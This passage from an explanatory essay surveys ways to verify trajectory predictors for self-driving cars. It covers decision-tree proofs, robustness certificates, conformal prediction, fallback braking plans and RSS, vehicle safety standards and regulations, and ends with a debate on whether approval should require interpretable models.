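- A small error in the measured history, such as a few centimetres of tracking noise, doesn't switch the forecast from "will wait" to "will cross".
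- The output includes dangerous futures, such as a car pulling out, even when they are unlikely.

A kinematic layer with suitable limits can guarantee that predicted motion is physically possible. Checking calibration requires enough recordings, and dangerous futures are the hardest to check because they are rare. If drivers pull out dangerously in one of 10,000 encounters, 100,000 recorded encounters will contain only about ten examples. A predictor could also cover every dangerous future by forecasting that any road user might go anywhere, but this would leave the planner no path.

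An assessor can test all these properties without understanding how the predictor works, but would need a proof to cover every input within a stated range rather than only the scenes tested.

### Proofs about decision trees

GRIT, the decision-tree method that Brewitt and colleagues compared with IGP2 and neural networks, illustrates how properties of a learned predictor can be proved. It estimates which exit a driver will take. Each exit has a tree that applies at most seven tests to features such as the car's lane, speed, angle and distance to oncoming traffic. The likelihood of the exit starts at 0.5, and each test result multiplies it by a learned weight.

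For example, a car at a T-junction may be in the correct lane for driving straight on (weight 1.97) but point more than 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, to the left (weight 0.30). The likelihood of driving straight on is then 0.29, calculated with unrounded weights, and an engineer can read the reason directly from the tree.

Brewitt and colleagues trained and tested the trees on inD and rounD, two collections of drone recordings. GRIT was about as accurate as the recurrent network at two of the three junctions and slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout.

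To prove a property, the researchers translated the trees into logical statements and used a program called an SMT solver to search for an input that violates the property. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input. The search averaged 65 milliseconds per tree.

At the T-junction, the solver proved that GRIT always rates a left turn as most likely when a car is in the left-turn lane. The equivalent property did not hold for the straight-on lane. In the counterexample, a car in that lane was 78 m from its goal, stationary, decelerating at 1 m/s² and pointing slightly to the left. GRIT assigned a probability of 80% to the left turn and 20% to driving straight on.

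Brewitt and colleagues consider this forecast reasonable, since the car might be about to turn from the wrong lane. They then proved a weaker property, that the model always gives driving straight on a probability above 20% when the car is in the correct lane. This limit is just below the 20.14% in the counterexample. Engineers learn how the model behaves by adjusting a requirement after it fails, but meeting the adjusted requirement is weaker evidence of safety than meeting one set in advance.

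The counterexample is also odd, because a stationary car can't decelerate without starting to reverse. The solver checks combinations of feature values that never occur on the road. A successful proof still holds and covers more cases than it needs to, but these combinations can make a sensible property fail.

The value of a proof also depends on how accurately the property is translated from words into logic. In the paper's appendix, the formula for the left-turn property has the two exits swapped. This is probably an error only in the text, but the same error in the code would have made the solver check the wrong property.

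The researchers checked two broader properties on all 47 trees. In 43 trees, being in the correct lane for an exit never lowered the likelihood of that exit. The second property was that the appearance of an oncoming car should not lower the likelihood that a stopped car will cross the oncoming lane, since the stopped car may be waiting for it to pass. This held in 44 trees.

*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* extends GRIT to scenes where buildings or vehicles hide part of the road. It adds features that record when information is missing. It also trains one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, so that the same trees work at 11 locations. The solver proved that hiding the oncoming traffic never makes the model more certain whether a car will go straight on or exit left.

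The researchers also expected a stopped car to be more likely to turn right across traffic if the oncoming lane was hidden than if it was visibly empty, but this property failed too. In the counterexample, another stopped car stood 8.5 m ahead, which explained the stop in either case. As in the first study, a recurrent network was the most accurate method overall.

These proofs cover the step from features to exits. If the map puts a car in the wrong lane, the forecast may be wrong even though the proof is still correct. The trees also don't forecast positions, so the self-driving car needs another component to work out when the driver will reach the exit.

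### Small errors in a network's input

The same kind of proof is much harder for a large network. A common type of artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 1,000 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off combinations to check. Researchers therefore usually certify only that the forecast stays accurate when the measured history is slightly wrong.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TrajPAC*, tested four pedestrian predictors on 15 trajectories from ETH/UCY. They allowed every coordinate in the histories of the pedestrian and the neighbours to change by up to 3 cm. Their method runs the network on many randomly changed histories and fits a linear function to the forecast error, with a margin that covers all the samples. The largest value of a linear function is easy to calculate. The number of samples must be at least

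(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

where ε is the share of random changes that may break the bound, η the chance that the guarantee itself fails, T the number of past positions and N the number of neighbours. With ε = η = 0.01, eight positions and four neighbours, that makes about 17,100 samples. AgentFormer failed to keep its average error below 1 m in 13 of the 15 cases, even though only the best of 20 forecasts counted. When a network passes, up to 1% of random changes may still break the limit.

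Randomized smoothing avoids this exception by changing the predictor. The software adds random noise to the history many times, runs the network on each version and takes the median of the outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the measured history is wrong by at most R, each coordinate of the median forecast stays between two percentiles of the noisy outputs:

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. More noise narrows this range of percentiles but makes the forecast less accurate.

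*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad et al., 2024) applied this method to three pedestrian predictors. Their average final error ranged from 1.14 m to 1.23 m, but the certified worst case ranged from 2.00 m to 2.07 m. In about half the examples, another pedestrian was inside the certified region, so a planner that treated the whole region as occupied would often miss gaps between pedestrians. The researchers estimated the percentiles from 100 samples, which adds some uncertainty to the limits.

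The certified change of 0.1 m is a combined distance over nine past positions, calculated as the square root of the summed squares. If all nine positions are wrong by the same amount, each can be off by only about 3 cm.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certified larger changes by allowing larger errors. For one pedestrian in the Hotel scene, they required every forecast, not just the best, to have an average error below a limit set between 2 m and 5 m. The certified changes ranged from 0.17 m to 0.73 m in total. At the 2 m limit, the method could certify only two of the four networks.

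The higher limits are too loose to rule out bad predictions. If a pedestrian is walking at 1.3 m/s and a network predicts that they will stand still, the average error over 4.8 seconds is 3.4 m, which is within a 4 m limit. TrajRS also compares forecasts with the pedestrian's actual path, so it can certify recorded examples but not a forecast made during a drive.

Smoothing can also merge two plausible futures, such as turning and waiting, into one that fits neither. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grouping similar outputs first, then smoothing each group separately.

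The researchers tested this on driving-simulator recordings of people choosing whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. They let the oncoming car proceed only if the predicted probability that the other driver would wait was above 95%. Both cars went in 2.5% of 200 cases with the new method, compared with 7.5% and 16.5% with two older kinds of smoothing. A car that always waited would score 0%, so a full comparison would also have to count unnecessary waits.

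All these certificates cover small errors in position. Tracking failures can cause much larger errors, as in the Tempe crash, where the software repeatedly discarded the pedestrian's history. A certificate for errors of a few centimetres also gives no assurance about predictions on an unfamiliar road.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a network's errors as given and measures how large they usually are. Suppose we want a circle around the position predicted three seconds ahead that contains the true position with a probability of at least 1 − δ. We run the predictor on k recordings that it has not seen in training, and sort the k errors from smallest to largest. The radius C of the circle is the error in place

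p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the new scene comes from the same kind of traffic as the recordings, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the k + 1 places in the sorted list. The probability that it is no larger than C is therefore at least p/(k + 1), which is at least 1 − δ.

With 19 recordings and δ = 0.1, p is 18. If the three largest errors are 2.1 m, 2.6 m and 3.8 m, the 18th smallest is 2.6 m, so a circle with this radius contains the true position at least 90% of the time. The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so it works equally well for an opaque transformer and a constant-velocity model.

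Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues use such circles in a planner in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022). If the car must stay 0.5 m away from a pedestrian, the planner keeps it 3.1 m from the predicted position. To cover a whole path of 12 steps with 90% probability, they divide the allowed failure probability by 12. This requires at least 119 recordings and makes the circles larger.

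The 90% is an average over all scenes. For example, nine in ten cars might drive straight on while the rest turn. If the circles contain 94% of the cars that drive straight on but only 54% of those that turn, the overall figure is still 90%. An authority would need separate figures for the situations it considers dangerous.

The guarantee can also fail when traffic differs from the calibration recordings. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) examines this on nuScenes by calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns. A version of the method that allows for such a shift reached 90.5% coverage, just above the 90% target.

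*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) adjusts the circles during the drive. In the usual form of this method, the software changes the allowed failure probability after each forecast:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the circle missed the true position and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.045, which makes the next circle larger, and a hit raises it by 0.005. The changes balance when one forecast in ten misses. But the car can measure the error of a three-second forecast only three seconds later, which may be too late to protect a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

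*When Environments Shift* (2026) instead enlarges the regions in advance to allow for differences between the traffic a car meets and the output of a generative model. In a simulator, the regions kept their stated coverage under several kinds of change.

Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the car's own actions don't affect how others move. This is roughly true when a car passes pedestrians at a distance, but not when it is merging. If the car starts leaving more room, other drivers may move into the gap, and the prediction errors measured before the change no longer apply.

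Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that respond to each other. They compared a single calibration with repeated calibration, in which the vehicles drive with the new safety margins, the software measures the errors again, and so on. A miss is a position outside the predicted region, and success means reaching the goal in time without a collision:

| | Two vehicles: misses (limit 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: misses (limit 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
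|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Calibrated and retrained repeatedly | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration made the margins far too large with two vehicles, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, the regions failed to contain the actual trajectory four times as often as they should have. The same method can therefore be too cautious or too optimistic, depending on how other vehicles respond.

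Repeated calibration settles if each change in the margins causes a smaller change in the next round. For example, if a 1 m change leads to one of 0.5 m and then 0.25 m, the margins approach a fixed value. Binny and Dixit prove this under assumptions about how smoothly the planner responds. However, when they ran more rounds with three vehicles and no retraining, the margins began to change again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating the margins can invalidate the guarantee, and corrects for the resulting change in errors.

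If the module were calibrated repeatedly on public roads, a company could measure how people respond to the new margins only by driving with them, so some of the evidence would be available only after approval.

### Monitors and fallback plans

A company can also stop relying on the forecast to prevent collisions. The network still helps plan an efficient drive, but a simpler component can overrule the plan.

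One such component monitors for unfamiliar scenes. The company trains several networks on the same data with different starting weights and compares their forecasts. If the predicted end points are usually within 1 m of each other but are 8 m apart at a strange junction, the car slows down. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines such a group of networks with conformal prediction and a safe fallback controller.

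A monitor can also watch the whole driving system. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents a monitor that predicts from camera images how likely a vehicle is to remain safe, and calibrates that probability. The tests used a simulated racing car, a pole balancing on a cart and small physical cars, which are much simpler than city traffic.

Monitors miss some failures because networks trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong forecast. Monitors also raise false alarms. One that checks ten times per second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks would interrupt the drive about once every ten seconds.

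A fallback plan gives a stronger guarantee. In *RADIUS* (2023), every manoeuvre, such as a three-second change of speed or a six-second lane change, ends with emergency braking. Suppose a car has a braking plan that stays clear of every position other road users could reach. While the car drives the first part of its current plan, the software looks for a new plan that also ends in a verified stop. The car switches to the new plan if the software finds one in time, and otherwise carries out the stop already checked. The car therefore always has a verified way to stop, even if every forecast from the network is wrong.

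Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses simple formulas instead of reachable sets. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. It defines the distance a car must keep from the car in front as

d = v_f ρ + ½aρ² + (v_f + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_p²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_f is the speed of the car behind, v_p the speed of the car in front and ρ the response time. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the car in front brakes at b_max. If the distance falls below d, the car behind must brake at b_min or harder once the response time has passed.

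Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The required distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

If the car behind may also brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 12.8 m. The result depends far more on the assumed braking than on any forecast. In dense traffic, other drivers often move into a 40 m gap, and the car has to drop back each time. With a 13 m gap the car keeps its place, but it can't stop in time if a wet road limits its braking to 4 m/s².

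With these safeguards, proof of safety depends on a few lines of arithmetic, the measured positions and speeds, the map and the assumed limits, rather than on millions of weights. An engineer can inspect all of these, but they can also be wrong. A checker that assumes vehicles don't move backwards could misjudge a towed pickup like the one that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix. No checker can protect a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. Stopping may also be dangerous on a motorway, even where the same stop would be safe in a side street.

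Forecast quality still matters because a poor predictor makes the checker intervene more often. Frequent hard braking is uncomfortable and can cause rear-end collisions, even if the self-driving car is not legally at fault.

### Standards and law

Vehicle safety standards require evidence about hazards and leave the choice of model largely to the developer. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people can avoid the harm, and sets stricter development rules for the worst hazards. These rules suit ordinary software better than neural networks. For instance, developers measure how much of the code their tests execute, but a single scene executes nearly all of a network's code, so full coverage is almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

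A network can also make a dangerous forecast without malfunctioning. A typical example is a predictor that never forecasts pedestrians outside crosswalks. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Developers who follow it find the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, reduce the known risks, and show that the unknown ones are acceptably rare.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training data, testing, and monitoring after release. It treats explainability as one way to support a safety argument, not as a requirement for every model.

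UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The evidence can include analysis, simulation, road tests and fleet data. A company can use any type of predictor, but it must explain why its evidence supports each claim, and independent assessors review the argument.

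UN and EU rules are binding where countries apply them. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and let the driver look away until the car asks them to take over. Its first version, from 2020, required the car to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle cutting in if the time to collision was more than

v_rel/(2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 m/s² is the assumed braking and 0.35 seconds is the reaction time. For a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A car can meet this rule with a good forecast or with fast braking, and the rule doesn't mention how the predictor works.

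The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and contains the criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour that Karle cites. Manufacturers must document their safety concept, undergo a safety management audit, pass tests and report problems after approval. Under both regulations, they must explain the system's functions and control strategies to the authority, which can also inspect confidential technical material. An assessor may therefore examine the predictor's internals, but neither regulation requires the assessor to be able to follow its calculations.

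In 2024 the UN adopted guidelines for automated driving systems in general, again based on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in use. Working groups then drafted a binding regulation along the same lines, scheduled for adoption in June 2026.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring interpretability, because high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. However, it exempts vehicles under type-approval law from most of its direct requirements, and the EU must instead take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Requiring an output that people can interpret, such as a labelled trajectory, is also much weaker than requiring a readable mechanism.

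### Whether approval should require a readable predictor

The best argument for requiring interpretable predictors is that tests can't establish very low risks quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a single death. A fleet of 1,000 cars running 20 hours a day would take about four years to drive that long. If the company updates the software during that time, it has to argue that the earlier hours still count as evidence.

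A readable model can reveal a rare fault without waiting for it to occur. The solver, for example, found GRIT's odd forecasts in milliseconds.

The argument against requiring readable models is that readable rules help only if somebody checks them, as the Tempe crash showed. Such a requirement could also keep more accurate networks off the road. Authorities already license human drivers based on a short test and their later record, without knowing how their brains predict traffic.

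The comparison with human drivers is only partly convincing, because all the cars in a fleet share their predictor's flaws, whereas one person's mistake isn't shared by every other driver. An authority therefore has good reason to ask for more than a driving test. But it could ask for an interpretable checker around the network and a slow, closely monitored release, which would limit the harm from a shared flaw without requiring anyone to interpret the network itself.

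Approval therefore doesn't have to depend on assessors inspecting how the predictor works. Existing rules don't require that, and a verified fallback can prevent some collisions whatever the network predicts. There is a stronger case that, where test data are too scarce to show that a danger is rare enough, assessors need some component whose behaviour they can work out in advance. The simpler that component is, the more cautiously the car will usually have to drive.
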